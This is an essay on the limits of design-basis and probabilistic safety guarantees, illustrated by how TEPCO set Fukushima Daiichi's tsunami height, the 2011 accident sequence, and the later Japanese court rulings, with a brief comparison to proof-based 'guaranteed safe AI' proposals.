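# Fukushima and the limits of design-basis assumptions in quantitative safety guarantees

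## What a design basis, a risk assessment and a proof each promise

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 13 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared the plant for a wave of about 6 metres.

The earthquake that raised the wave had already cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three reactors then in operation shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and the systems that remove the heat need power. Emergency diesel generators supplied it for most of an hour. Then the sea flooded the site, almost all the generators stopped, cooling failed, and the fuel in all three reactors melted. The release of radioactivity forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) gives a higher figure for the wave,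 14 to 15 metres. The report is by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards, and its figure is the run-up, the height the water reached at its furthest point inland.

A nuclear plant can meet every requirement for a 6-metre wave and still have no defence against a 13-metre one. Any quantitative safety guarantee is limited in the same way, because its figures apply only while the conditions assumed in its model hold. Nuclear engineers have long relied on two such guarantees, the design basis and the probabilistic risk assessment, and some AI researchers now hope to develop a third for AI systems, mathematical proof. Whether the experience with reactors applies to AI depends partly on what each guarantee promises and under what conditions.

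### The design basis

A design basis is the set of conditions that a plant must withstand safely, such as an earthquake of a certain strength, the break of a certain pipe or a wave of a certain height. For each hazard, engineers choose a bounding event, which they expect to be more severe than anything the plant will actually face. They then show by calculation that the plant would survive it without releasing more radioactivity than the rules allow.

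The choice of event is largely a matter of judgement. In the 1960s and 1970s, according to the IAEA, engineers commonly took the strongest earthquake on record in the region, made it somewhat stronger, and assumed it would strike as close to the site as possible. They added the margin to make up for the short record, since a few centuries of observation may not include the strongest earthquake a fault can produce.

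The calculation that follows is deterministic. Under the IAEA glossary's definition, this means that engineers give each key parameter a single value, treat that value as certain, and leave aside how probable the different sequences of events are. This is practical because the plant either passes or fails, and a regulator can check the working. But the result includes no estimate of how often a worse event will occur, or of how the plant will behave when it does. Engineers call an event more severe than those in the design basis, or different in kind, a beyond-design-basis event.

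Such an event need not end in disaster. The 2011 earthquake shook most of the reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi considerably harder than their designers had estimated, but the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had notably damaged safety equipment. Japanese engineers had built in generous margins against earthquakes but nothing comparable against floods.

### The probabilistic risk assessment

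A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates how often accidents should occur. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) produced the first comprehensive one for nuclear plants, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. It exposed a weakness in the older method of designing for a bounding event, because the most severe accident does not necessarily contribute the most risk. Designers had used the break of a large coolant pipe as their bounding event, but the study found that the break of a small pipe, a milder accident, could contribute more to the total risk, as *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) recounts.

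The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* sets out the procedure for a risk assessment. Analysts start from an initiating event, a disturbance such as a broken pipe or the loss of grid power, and estimate how often it happens. They then draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each system the plant needs in response works or fails. Every path through the tree is an accident sequence, and some paths end in safe recovery while others end in damage to the reactor core. To estimate the probability that a system fails, analysts draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to combinations of smaller failures, such as a pump that does not start or a valve that sticks. They calculate the frequency of each sequence that ends in core damage and add these frequencies. The sum is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the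 nuclear fuel.

In an invented example, a plant loses grid power once in 20 years on average and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the generators fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. One time in ten, the crew fails to restore power before the batteries run out. Multiplying 1/20 by 1/10,000 by 1/10 gives one core damage accident in 2 million years from this sequence. A real PRA adds up thousands of sequences. Siu and colleagues gathered recent estimates for 61 American reactors, and the totals ranged from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, with a median of about 5 in 100,000.

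Many PRAs also give an uncertainty range for the frequency they calculate, but that range does not account for accident sequences nobody thought to include. After 2011, critics complained that PRAs had not predicted what happened at Fukushima. Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, replied that PRAs were never meant to predict accidents. They said that a PRA sets out what analysts currently know about possible accidents, that it reduces the gaps in that knowledge without removing them, and that the NRC never bases a decision on PRA results alone. They added that inspectors and monitoring programmes check whether a model's assumptions remain appropriate. This is a fair defence of how the NRC uses PRAs, and it implies that a core damage frequency covers only the scenarios in the model.

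### The formal proof

A formal proof derives a conclusion from premises through logical steps that a computer can check. If the steps are valid, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. Suppose a car travels at no more than 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, so it stops within 40 metres of where the brakes engage. On an icy road, where the brakes slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, the same car needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the car because the premise about braking is false.

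*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims to bring guarantees of this type to AI. The paper uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

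The nuclear guarantees carry conditions similar to "relative to the world model." A plant is safe under its design basis if nothing worse than the bounding event occurs. A core damage frequency is accurate if the analysts have found the sequences that matter and have the failure rates right. Both guarantees hold if their stated assumptions are true, and leave open what happens otherwise. There is nothing wrong with such conditions, since critics can see exactly what to question when they are written down. Siu and colleagues consider it a strength of a well-documented PRA that a reviewer can find its assumptions and try others. Problems arise when people quote the number without its condition.

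### The chance that the assumptions fail

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to put the condition back. An expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion has calculated its probability given that the argument is sound. The probability that people care about also includes the cases in which the argument is unsound. Applied to the assumptions behind a guarantee, and with the upright bar read as "given that", their formula is:

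P(failure) = P(failure | assumptions hold) × P(assumptions hold) + P(failure | assumptions fail) × P(assumptions fail)

The makers of a hypothetical system have shown that it fails once in 10 million years if their assumptions hold. In any given year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assumptions fail, and if they do, the system fails half the time. The case where the assumptions hold adds almost exactly 1 in 10 million to the yearly chance of failure. The case where they fail adds 1/1,000 times 1/2, or 1 in 2,000. The total is about 1 in 2,000 a year, some 5,000 times the stated figure.

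Nearly all of this total comes from the second product, and a better proof changes only the first. If the makers improved their analysis a hundredfold, to one failure in a billion years, the total would fall by about 0.02 per cent. A perfect proof, with a conditional failure rate of zero, would reduce it only slightly more. Ord and colleagues make the same point about reports that call a catastrophe impossible. Such a report sets the first product to zero but leaves the second unchanged. Halving the chance that the assumptions fail would halve the total, and so would a design that survived three out of four such failures.

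The weak point of the exercise is that nobody can measure the two numbers in the second product well. Ord and colleagues concede this and argue that crude values are enough. As a rough guide to how often scientific arguments are seriously flawed, they cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also point to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, which ran for five years on a safety argument with a gap that its experts had missed. But when two other researchers closed the gap, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so a machine can be safe even when the argument for its safety is flawed.

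An error in a risk assessment could as easily make a middling probability too high as too low. When the stated risk is below one in a billion, an error is more likely to have made it too low, because almost any other value is higher. Some stated risks are far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any human argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records, for example, that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> when speaking about the chance that the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva would create a dangerous black hole.

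Some doubt always remains about a safety argument, but Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument reduces it, because both would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. The physicists who assessed the collider used two arguments in this way. They argued first that any black holes it produced would decay at once, and second that if stable black holes were dangerous, dense stars would not have survived as long as they have. How much the second argument reduces the doubt depends on whether it is independent of the first, which is also an assumption.

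The formula also covers two situations that differ in practice. An assumption about the weather may hold for thirty years and then fail, while an assumption about geology may already have been false when the plant opened. In the second case, the probability assigned to the assumption measures the analysts' uncertainty, uneventful years are only weak evidence that it is true, and every plant that relies on it shares the error.

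### How an assumption fails

The simplest failure is setting a known quantity too low. TEPCO's engineers knew that tsunamis strike the Japanese coast, and the plant's design basis included one, but its assumed height was too low. More data and wider margins help with this kind of error because people already know which number might be wrong.

A hazard left out altogether is harder to deal with, because a margin on the listed quantities does not protect against it. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons from the Castle Bravo nuclear test and got 15. According to Ord and colleagues, they understood the physics but had left out of their model the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. PRAs have had similar gaps. Siu and colleagues report that analysts developed detailed fire models only after a 1975 fire at the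 Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and that American regulators took up accidents during shutdown after a French study found that their risk could, in some conditions, rival the risk at full power. An omission can also produce an estimate that looks merely too low. The method that TEPCO used for its later tsunami estimates assumed, the IAEA notes, that no tsunami-generating earthquake would occur in the stretch of ocean trench opposite the plant.

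The last way is a wrong claim that failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the rule that makes the claim attractive: if each of two redundant components fails at most one time in *n*, and the failures are independent, both fail at most one time in *n*². On paper, two mediocre safeguards together provide excellent protection. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards, can raise the true figure from one in *n*² back towards one in *n*. If the cause is a flood that reaches both components, how often the flood comes matters far more than the failure rate of either component.

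Engineers try to prevent this through diversity, by giving redundant components different working principles, makers or locations. Fukushima Daiichi had some diversity, since ten of its thirteen emergency diesel generators were cooled by sea water and three by air. According to the IAEA, the wave wrecked the seawater pumps, which left the water-cooled generators without cooling. Two of the air-cooled generators seem not to have flooded, but their switchgear was in a basement that did. Only one of the thirteen generators kept running. If each had failed independently one time in 100, the chance of losing twelve at once would have been about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup>.

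## How the tsunami height for Fukushima Daiichi was set

TEPCO obtained the construction permits for the plant's six reactors between 1966 and 1972, and for each it assumed a maximum tsunami height of 3.122 metres. All heights in this section are measured from O.P. (Onahama Peil), the reference sea level for the Fukushima plants. TEPCO based its assumption on a single event, using the level reached near the site by the tsunami from the May 1960 earthquake off Chile.

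The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes this as common practice at the time. Geologists were only beginning to accept plate tectonics, and engineers expected no earthquake above magnitude 8.5. The Chilean earthquake measures 9.5 on the modern moment magnitude scale, which seismologists introduced in the late 1970s. The report adds that the millimetres in TEPCO's figure have no significance for a wave several metres high.

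The site was originally a bluff about 30 metres high, which TEPCO cut down to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4. According to *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015), the company did this because lower ground made it easier to bring in equipment and pump sea water, and because it put the reactors nearer to bedrock, which shakes less. The new ground level was still almost 7 metres above the assumed wave, but any flood higher than 10 metres would now reach the reactor buildings.

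Several new estimates followed before 2011. The last in the table comes from Synolakis and Kânoğlu, the others from the National Research Council.

| Date | Basis | Height at Fukushima Daiichi (metres above O.P.) | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | 1960 Chile tsunami | 3.122 | Used it for the permits |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 | Raised seawater pumps |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 and about 5.0 | Nothing further |
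| 2008 | Magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2, flooding land up to 15.7 | Asked for more study |
| 2008 | Model of the tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 | Asked for more study, surveyed deposits |
| 2009 | 2002 method with new sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 | Raised seawater pumps again |
| 2010 | Internal review after another Chilean earthquake | 5.7 | Declared the plant safe |

TEPCO changed the plant in response to tsunami estimates of about 6 metres, which came from the industry's standard method. It made no changes in response to estimates of 8 metres or more, which were based on earthquakes that the method left out.

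### The 2002 method

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002) gave plant operators a common procedure for calculating a design wave. Until then, the government's guideline had required designers to consider tsunamis but did not specify how.

Engineers first search the literature on past tsunamis for the one that affected the site most, then build a computer model of the fault that caused it. The model treats the fault as a flat rectangle on which the rock slips by the same distance everywhere. Nine numbers describe it, including its length, width, depth, tilt and slip. The slip moves the sea floor and the water above it, and a simulation follows the resulting wave to the coast. To test the model, the engineers divide the recorded height at each place by the calculated height. The geometric mean of these ratios should be between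 0.95 and 1.05, so that the model is right on average, and their geometric standard deviation should be below 1.45, so that the model is not far wrong in most places.

The engineers then turn to future earthquakes. Along the Japan Trench and the southern Kuril Trench, where the Pacific plate slides beneath Japan, the society marked out eight regions. Each region has a standard fault, and its magnitude is the largest on record there. Two formulas connect the magnitude with the size of the fault:

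M<sub>0</sub> = μ × L × W × D

log<sub>10</sub> M<sub>0</sub> = 1.5 × M<sub>w</sub> + 9.1

L and W are the length and width of the fault, D is the slip, and μ is the rigidity of the rock. Their product, the seismic moment M<sub>0</sub>, measures the earthquake's physical size in newton metres. M<sub>w</sub> is the moment magnitude, and each additional unit of magnitude multiplies the seismic moment by 10<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 32.

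Engineers can't know exactly how the next fault to break will lie, so they vary the standard fault's position, depth, direction, tilt and angle of slip within a reasonable range, such as one standard deviation of past values. They simulate a tsunami for each combination, keep the one that raises the water highest at the site, and add the average high tide. The resulting design wave must also exceed every tsunami recorded at the site or calculated for it from past earthquakes. The society reported that its design waves were on average twice as high as the historical ones.

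The procedure gave a tsunami height of 5.7 metres for Fukushima Daiichi, so TEPCO raised the pumps that supplied seawater to the emergency diesel generators and emergency cooling systems.

These steps provide a margin for errors in the fault's geometry, but hardly any for errors in the earthquake's magnitude. The society's engineers wrote that where earthquakes had repeatedly struck a plate boundary, the largest one in each region would already have occurred. They did not vary the magnitude directly and relied on the other variations to cover its uncertainty. The society's largest historical magnitude for the region of the 1938 earthquakes off Fukushima was 7.9, but Synolakis and Kânoğlu say that TEPCO used about 7.5. The highest value in any of the eight regions was 8.6.

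Varying the angles and depths therefore could not produce a magnitude 9 earthquake anywhere along the trench, or a rupture that ran through several regions at once. An earthquake of magnitude 9.0 has about 45 times the seismic moment of one of magnitude 7.9, by the society's formula. The society's model of the 1938 earthquake has a fault 100 kilometres long and 60 kilometres wide that slipped 2.3 metres. The 2011 rupture was about 500 kilometres long and 200 kilometres wide, and the fault slipped 10 metres on average, according to the National Research Council.

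The method also gave very different results for plants on the same coast. Tohoku Electric Power Company applied it in 2002 to Onagawa, north of Fukushima, and obtained 13.6 metres, because the record there included earthquakes that the company modelled at magnitudes 8.3 and 8.6. Synolakis and Kânoğlu find it inconceivable that plants so close together had such different design earthquakes. The difference was defensible if each stretch of the plate boundary had its own characteristic earthquake, as many Japanese seismologists assumed. But that assumption rested on a few centuries of records, and the final check could not expose a mistake in it, because the engineers compared the design wave with those same records.

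In the preface to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016), the committee chairman explained that the engineers had used the largest recorded tsunami as their benchmark on the assumption that users would actively incorporate new knowledge. The new edition acknowledges that information about past tsunamis was insufficient and adds probabilistic methods to the deterministic one.

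### The evidence against it

Months later, in July 2002, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, the government body that assesses earthquake hazards, concluded that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench. Earthquakes near the trench had caused great tsunamis in the north in 1896 and in the south in 1677, but none was recorded from the stretch off Fukushima between them. The civil engineers' method assumed that such earthquakes do not happen there, whereas the headquarters treated the whole trench as one zone, so the gap in the record might only mean that none had happened there yet.

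*Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a timeline that TEPCO compiled after the accident, describes the company's response. It explains that no tsunami was known to have started on that part of the trench, so there was no fault model from which to calculate one. TEPCO left the statement to be addressed in the civil engineers' work on probabilistic methods, and its own staff published a trial study of that kind in 2006.

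On 13 July 869 the Jogan tsunami flooded the plain around Sendai, north of the plant, and chroniclers wrote that it had turned the plain into a broad expanse of water. A Soviet catalogue listed the tsunami in 1974, with an estimated magnitude of 8.6 and references to 19 earlier studies. Synolakis and Kânoğlu therefore reject the excuse, which some engineers gave after the accident, that nobody had documented it before 2001. That year, Minoura and colleagues estimated from deposits left by tsunamis that waves of this size return every 800 to 1,100 years, and by then 1,132 years had passed since the last one.

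It was still unclear how far south the 869 tsunami had been dangerous. TEPCO surveyed the coast for tsunami deposits between November 2009 and March 2010. It found some north of the plant, at heights of 0.5 to 4 metres, and none to the south. Deposits show the minimum height the water reached at a place, but a lack of them is weak evidence that no wave came, because a tsunami that strikes a cliff may leave no deposits. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a Japanese seismologist who said the plant's site had no record of great tsunami damage because a high cliff had stood there before TEPCO removed it.

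Research elsewhere had also weakened the idea that a region's past earthquakes show how large its future ones can be. In 1975 the seismologist Ando used the history of another Japanese trench to argue that successive great earthquakes differ in size and that the last one need not be the largest possible. After the magnitude 9 earthquake off Sumatra in 2004, Stein and Okal in 2007 and McCaffrey in 2008 suggested that any subduction zone, where one plate slides under another, might produce an earthquake of that size. According to the National Research Council, Japanese disaster planners do not appear to have considered these studies.

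The government's hazard maps did not reflect them either. The 2009 map divided north-eastern Japan into five zones and gave each a probability based on its own history. It showed a high chance of an earthquake within 20 years where the 2011 earthquake began, but with a magnitude of only about 7.7. Its makers did not consider a rupture that crossed zones. The National Research Council also suspects that the historical magnitudes were too low, because older scales level off for very large earthquakes. One seismologist measured the 2011 earthquake by the older surface-wave method and got 8.2.

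These maps also help TEPCO's defence. The headquarters warned of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake in 2002, but its 2005 map put the maximum off Fukushima and neighbouring Miyagi at 7.7 to 8.0. TEPCO could have cited that map as official support for assuming a smaller earthquake.

### The trial calculations and the warning

In 2006 the government revised its guide for earthquake safety at nuclear plants, added an explicit provision on tsunamis, and told operators to re-examine their plants. During this review, in 2008, TEPCO finally calculated the tsunami that the headquarters' earthquake would cause. It placed a fault model for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima and obtained waves of 8.4 to 10.2 metres. Because water can rise well above the height of the incoming wave when it runs onto land or strikes a wall, the calculated flooding was higher, at 13.7 to 15.7 metres, with the highest value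 at the southern end of the site.

A second calculation used a model of the Jogan tsunami by the seismologist Kenji Satake and his colleagues. Satake had sat on the committee behind the 2002 method. The calculation gave waves of 8.7 to 9.2 metres, which would have stayed below the plant's ground level only if the water rose no further as it came ashore.

TEPCO called both results trial calculations and did not use them for design. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the company's nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to examine the fault models. TEPCO staff told the National Research Council that the society expected to need about three years, from 2009 to 2012, and to publish a new method in 2013. The company would then have had to recalculate the wave for each plant before designing and building any protection.

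In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a senior geologist at a government-affiliated research institute, warned a government panel reviewing TEPCO's interim safety report about the danger of large tsunamis and pointed to the Jogan data. TEPCO's timeline mentions the exchange only as "some indication of Jogan Earthquake". The following month the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, asked for appropriate responses as research on the Jogan tsunami progressed. The timeline records no deadline. TEPCO briefed the agency on the tsunami in August and September, also asked the civil engineers to study it, and began its survey of deposits.

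Meanwhile TEPCO continued to use the 2002 method. In 2009, with new data on the sea floor and tides, the method gave 6.1 metres. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, the regulator did not receive this estimate until 7 March 2011. In November 2010 TEPCO presented another study at an international symposium. The highest expected water level was again 5.7 metres, from a 4.4-metre tsunami and a 1.3-metre tide, and the company announced that it had confirmed the safety of its plants.

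Synolakis and Kânoğlu consider this study faulty even on its own assumptions. TEPCO obtained almost the same height from a magnitude 9.5 earthquake off Chile and from one of about 7.5 just offshore, which they find puzzling. The smallest grid squares in its simulation were 20 metres across, too large to show the details of the breakwater. Above all, TEPCO seems to have taken the wave's height near the shore as the height of the flood, as if the sea had simply risen to that level. A finer grid and a proper run-up calculation would have corrected these mistakes, but neither would have made the assumed earthquake larger.

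### Whether TEPCO should have acted

TEPCO staff gave the National Research Council's committee three reasons why the company had not built protection after the 2008 calculations. There was no record of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 off Fukushima. Neither the civil engineers nor government agencies believed that a large tsunami source existed there. And nobody had yet determined the source of the Jogan tsunami, so more surveys of deposits were needed.

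The last of these is the best supported, since Satake's own 2009 paper concluded that more surveys were needed to determine the source. There was indeed no record, but the headquarters had questioned how much that mattered. The claim about government agencies is only partly right, because it fits the hazard maps but not the headquarters' 2002 statement.

The committee had no mandate to judge TEPCO's preparations, but it found the company's apparent lack of urgency puzzling. TEPCO had acted on each modest rise in the estimated wave height, and it had acted quickly on earthquakes. After an earthquake damaged another TEPCO plant in 2007, the company gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire-fighting system that could inject water into the reactors. A wall against a 10-metre tsunami might have required major work on the harbour, but the committee listed cheaper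 steps, such as raising the generators, batteries and switchgear, sealing the entrances to buildings, or keeping spare equipment on higher ground. It cautioned that even these might not have been enough in 2011, though they might have reduced the damage and given the operators more time.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu reject that caution. They compare it to the defence of a driver who followed too closely and argues that his brakes might have failed anyway. In their view, TEPCO should have designed for an earthquake of at least magnitude 8.2, because good practice was to assume that the largest earthquake known on a coast could strike anywhere along it. They believe that generators 6 metres above the plant's ground level would probably have survived, and estimate that moving them would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also point to the Onagawa plant. When its designers prepared for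 licensing in 1968, interviews with local people suggested a highest wave of about 3 metres, close to TEPCO's figure. The designers also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, although they didn't know how high either had been at the site, and set the ground level at 14.8 metres.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu wrote their article in 2015, after the disaster had shown which warning mattered. Before 2011, a utility had to consider many hazards on which scientists disagreed, and it could not rebuild its plants for every new hypothesis. Synolakis and Kânoğlu ask how much evidence should force an operator or regulator to act, and who should decide, but they do not propose a threshold. This uncertainty is a much weaker reason to put off a cheap precaution than an expensive one. A company that thinks there is a small chance of a flood above 10 metres may reasonably hesitate to build a new sea wall and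 still move its generators uphill while the experts deliberate.

Three years before the accident, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. This is the most striking fact against the company, because the 2011 flood reached about 15.5 metres, but the calculation did not describe the tsunami that occurred. It assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.2, whereas the real one was magnitude 9.0 and, by the society's formula, had about 16 times the seismic moment. The heights also differed at the shore, where the calculated wave was at most 10.2 metres high and the real one about 13. Because 15.7 metres was the maximum at the southern end, a wall shaped to fit the calculation might have been too low elsewhere. TEPCO correctly argued after the accident that the 2011 earthquake was larger and covered a wider area than either the one the headquarters had described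 or the one in Satake's model.

The 2008 model agreed with the observed flood at one point, and for the wrong reasons, so the match does not show that the model was accurate. The calculation did show that an earthquake far smaller than the worst conceivable could put several metres of water on ground that TEPCO had treated as dry. Neither that conclusion nor the case for protecting the generators depended on foreseeing a magnitude 9 earthquake. Much of the dispute over foreseeability is about whether TEPCO had to foresee the tsunami that came, or only some tsunami high enough to flood the plant.

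### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the state was liable for failing to make TEPCO act. About 3,700 evacuees sought compensation from the state in four lawsuits. Three of the four high courts found the state responsible, Nuclear Engineering International reported. On 17 June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled in all four cases that the state was not liable.

According to a summary by JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, the court reasoned that there was still a substantial possibility of an accident even if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act. The court noted that the 2002 assessment assumed a magnitude 8.2 earthquake and the actual one was 9.1, so a sea wall built to the assessment would very probably not have kept the water out. This argument is strong if the remedy is a sea wall, but weaker if it is a watertight door or a generator on a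 hill, which would help against a flood from any source.

One of the four judges, Mamoru Miura, disagreed. He emphasised that, because nuclear accidents are so serious, the law lets the minister order improvements when a tsunami endangers a plant. A lawyer quoted in Stars and Stripes (2022) complained that the court had not given a unified view of the 2002 assessment, on which the lower courts had divided. Lower courts have since followed the majority. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court cited the ruling when it cleared the state and ordered TEPCO alone to pay about 90 million yen to 103 plaintiffs, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026).

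In the only criminal trial, the Tokyo District Court in 2019 acquitted three former executives (the chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto) of professional negligence, ruling that they could not have foreseen the massive tsunami. The Tokyo High Court upheld the verdict in 2023. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto final, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. It dismissed the case against Katsumata because he had died.

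Judges in a civil suit by TEPCO's shareholders reached a different conclusion from much the same evidence. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, then about 94 billion dollars. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges found that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it, and that the 15.7-metre estimate was also credible. They held that a nuclear operator has a duty to prevent an accident even if the possibility is remote, and that protective work would have taken about two years. On that estimate, work begun in July 2008 would have been finished before the tsunami.

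On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court, and the case was still pending there in the latest record (USALI, *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*).

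## What the tsunami did at four nuclear plants

The earthquake and tsunami struck five nuclear plants on Japan's north-eastern coast. Higashidori, the northernmost, had its only reactor shut for maintenance and was undamaged. At the other four, seawater reached equipment that helped cool the reactors, but fuel melted only at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO ran both Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini, which is 12 kilometres further south. Tohoku Electric owned Onagawa, the plant nearest the epicentre, and the Japan Atomic Power Company owned Tokai Daini, the southernmost.

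Most of the heights in the table come from the National Research Council. TEPCO's *Report on investigation results regarding tsunami* gives the position and condition of every generator at the company's two plants, and Ibaraki Prefecture's *津波対策* ("Tsunami countermeasures") gives the position of the generators at Tokai Daini. Heights are in metres above O.P., except at Tokai Daini, whose operator measures from mean sea level in Tokyo Bay, which is about 0.7 metres above O.P. A reactor reaches cold shutdown when its cooling water falls below 100°C.

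| | Fukushima Daiichi | Fukushima Daini | Onagawa | Tokai Daini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave height | 13 | 9 | 13 | 5.4 |
| Ground at main buildings | 10 (Units 1–4), 13 (Units 5–6) | 12 | 14.8 | 8 |
| Emergency generators | Ten below 6, three between 10 and 13.2 | 0 | 14.8 | 0.7 |
| Seawater pumps | 4 | 4 | In pits dug into the 14.8-metre ground | 3.3, behind a 6.1-metre wall |
| Grid lines left | None | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 | None |
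| Generators left | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Outcome | Meltdowns in Units 1–3; cold shutdown of Units 5 and 6 on 20 March | Cold shutdown on 12–15 March | Cold shutdown by early 12 March | Cold shutdown on 15 March |

### Fukushima Daiichi, step by step

The earthquake began at 14:46, and by 14:47 Units 1, 2 and 3 had shut down automatically. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already shut for maintenance or inspection. At 14:48 the plant lost grid power because the shaking had toppled a transmission tower and wrecked equipment in a substation. The emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, and cooling continued as designed.

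The Japan Meteorological Agency warned of a 3-metre tsunami at 14:49. It raised the estimate to 6 metres at 15:15 and to 10 metres or more at 15:30, after the first, smaller wave had arrived.

TEPCO's *Arrival times of tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station site* reconstructs the main wave from 44 photographs, after correcting a camera clock that ran about seven minutes fast. The wave came in two steps. The first, several metres high, put a little water on the 10-metre ground at about 15:35:30. The second reached about 15 metres above O.P. at the buildings. It began to flood the site on a large scale at about 15:36:17 and covered the fuel tanks within half a minute.

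Within five minutes Units 1 to 5 had lost all alternating current, which drives the large pumps. Units 1, 2 and 4 soon also lost direct current, which comes from batteries and runs instruments, controls and many valves. Their control rooms went dark, and the operators read their emergency manuals by flashlight. A Japanese government inquiry quoted by the National Research Council found that the manuals did not cover the loss of all power and were written on the assumption that the control-room instruments worked. Workers took batteries out of vehicles to get a few gauges working again.

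Unit 1 failed first. It had an isolation condenser, which cools the reactor's steam in a tank of water and needs no pump. According to the IAEA, when the protection system loses battery power, it closes the condenser's valves, as it would to contain a pipe break. This may be why the condenser did not work, although investigators have not confirmed the position of every valve. The fuel was probably damaged between about 19:00 and 22:00 that evening.

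Unit 3 still had its batteries. A pump driven by the reactor's own steam cooled it until 11:36 on 12 March, and about an hour later a larger steam-driven pump took over. Early on 13 March the operators switched it off, because steam pressure had fallen so low that they feared its turbine would break and release radioactive steam. They planned to use a fire pump instead, which works only at low pressure. But the valves that should have kept the pressure down did not open, and the core went without cooling for seven hours.

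At Unit 2 a steam-driven pump ran for about 70 hours, although the operators had lost control of it and at first did not know whether it was running. The fuel was probably damaged on the evening of 14 March or during the following night.

The overheated fuel cladding reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which leaked into the reactor buildings. The Unit 1 building exploded at 15:36 on 12 March, a day after the main wave. Workers had just finished laying hoses to inject sea water and cables to bring in power, and the debris damaged both. The Unit 3 building exploded on 14 March and the Unit 4 building on 15 March. Unit 4's reactor contained no fuel, and investigators concluded that hydrogen had reached its building from Unit 3 through shared exhaust pipes.

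### The generator at Unit 6

TEPCO found that six of the thirteen emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi had flooded, including one already out of service for inspection. Another six stayed dry but were unusable, because four had lost their cooling water and the two air-cooled ones had lost their switchgear, the electrical panels that carry a generator's power to the pumps.

The thirteenth generator, 6B, kept running. It was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps, and it stood at 13.2 metres in its own building, where the flood was shallow. Its switchgear also survived because the water did not enter Unit 6's reactor building, although some of the panels there were only 1 metre above O.P.

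Generator 6B supplied Unit 6 at once, but Unit 5 had no power for its main pumps and began to heat up. At 01:40 on 12 March a relief valve opened by itself to let off pressure. TEPCO had installed connections that let neighbouring units share power, but only in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6). That morning workers linked Unit 5 to generator 6B, which could then run the pumps and valves for cooling both reactors. Units 1 to 4 could not share power this way because both units in each pair had lost their generators.

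### Common-cause failure

The loss of the generators at Fukushima Daiichi was a common-cause failure. An example shows how much such failures can matter. Suppose a plant has two generators, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 demands. If the plant loses grid power once in ten years, it should lose all power once in 100,000 years.

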